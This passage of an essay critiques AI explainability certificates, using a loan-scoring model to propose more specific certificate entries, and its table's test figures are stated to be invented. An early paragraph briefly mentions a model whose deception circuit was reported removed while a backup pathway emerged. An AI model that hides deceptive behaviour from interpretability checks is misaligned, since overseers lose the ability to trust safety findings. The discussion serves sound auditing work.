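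Findings can also go out of date without anyone noticing. In another example from Barez and colleagues, a report concludes that developers have removed the circuit for deceptive behaviour, but a backup pathway has since emerged. A steering vector that stops working on unfamiliar inputs doesn't produce an error message. In either case, a certificate based on the original tests would still look valid.

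The look of mechanistic evidence may make the mistake more likely. Zemla and Corral cite a study in which people rated their understanding of neuroscience higher when shown images of brain activity than when shown a bar graph with the same information. The study didn't test attribution graphs, but they could have a similar effect on readers of a safety case.

Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state what their analysis covered and word their claims accordingly. A researcher might report finding no deception circuit among the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than claim that no such circuit exists. This is good advice, partly because another team can check the narrower claim. They also recommend combining mechanistic analysis with behavioural tests, adversarial evaluation and, where possible, formal verification.

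### What a better certificate would say

An explainability certificate could be just as specific. For the loan scorer, it might replace the vague entries below with more useful ones. The test results are invented.

| Item | Vague entry | More useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Users | Refused applicants with no training in statistics |
| Scope | The lender's AI | Version 3 of the scorer and its refusal letters, but not the software that filters applications first |
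| Kind of reason | Explanations | Rationales: changing the stated factors changed the decision, though other causes may also have contributed |
| Test | Applicants found the letters clear | Applicants predicted 7 of 10 further decisions correctly, compared with 5 of 10 for applicants who received empty letters |
| Not examined | None stated | The network's internal computation, and applicants with debt payments above 2,000 euros |

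A certifier could take some of these categories from the draft of TS 6254, which lists completeness, depth, the scope of the information and the audience's expertise among the properties of explanation needs.

The entry on the kind of reason is probably the most important. A certificate for justifications could also be honest and useful, but an applicant who plans to pay off debts needs to know whether those debts affected the decision.

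The test entry draws on the experiments with readers. Chromik and colleagues' results support asking people for predictions instead of ratings. Eiband and colleagues suggest that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones to separate the effect of the content from the effect of receiving any explanation at all, and a certifier could make the same comparison.

Adding detail to a certificate won't help people who don't read it. Even people who are given an explanation may not understand it. Kaur and colleagues gave their participants standard tutorials, but few could then accurately describe what the charts showed. The most prominent words on the certificate therefore matter more than the small print. A certificate headed "Refusal letters tested with applicants" would mislead fewer people than one headed "explainable AI".

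Mentioning the mechanism may also help. Zemla and Corral cite a study in which people judged their own understanding more accurately when asked how the parts of a ballpoint pen enable it to work than when asked how the pen works. A sentence such as "Nobody has examined how the network combines these factors" might have a similar effect on buyers, though a study about pens is weak evidence for this.

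Providers may not want such a certificate. Seth and Sankarapu argue that pressure to release products quickly, competition between countries and the convenience of simple measures favour shallow tests over deep ones. If so, few companies will publish a long list of what nobody examined unless a regulator or a large customer insists.

Many people rely on certificates because they can't do the checking themselves, and a certifier who prints "explainable" in large letters can foresee that some of them will take the model to be understood. The word is a poor choice for a certificate, since even the people who write the standards have disagreed about what it means. A certifier might reply that a certificate covers only what its text says, and that buyers are responsible for reading it. That is a fair defence against a charge of dishonesty, and a reasonable answer to a bank whose risk department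 can read the scope and ask for the test report, but it doesn't help people who can't do that checking.

The certifier could also point out that people can rely on a kettle's safety mark without understanding the kettle. They can do so because the tests behind the mark cover the ways a kettle is likely to hurt someone. A comparable certificate for a loan scorer would report tests for the harms that matter, such as a difference in approval rates between two districts. A buyer worried about discrimination would learn more from that result than from a certificate of explainability.
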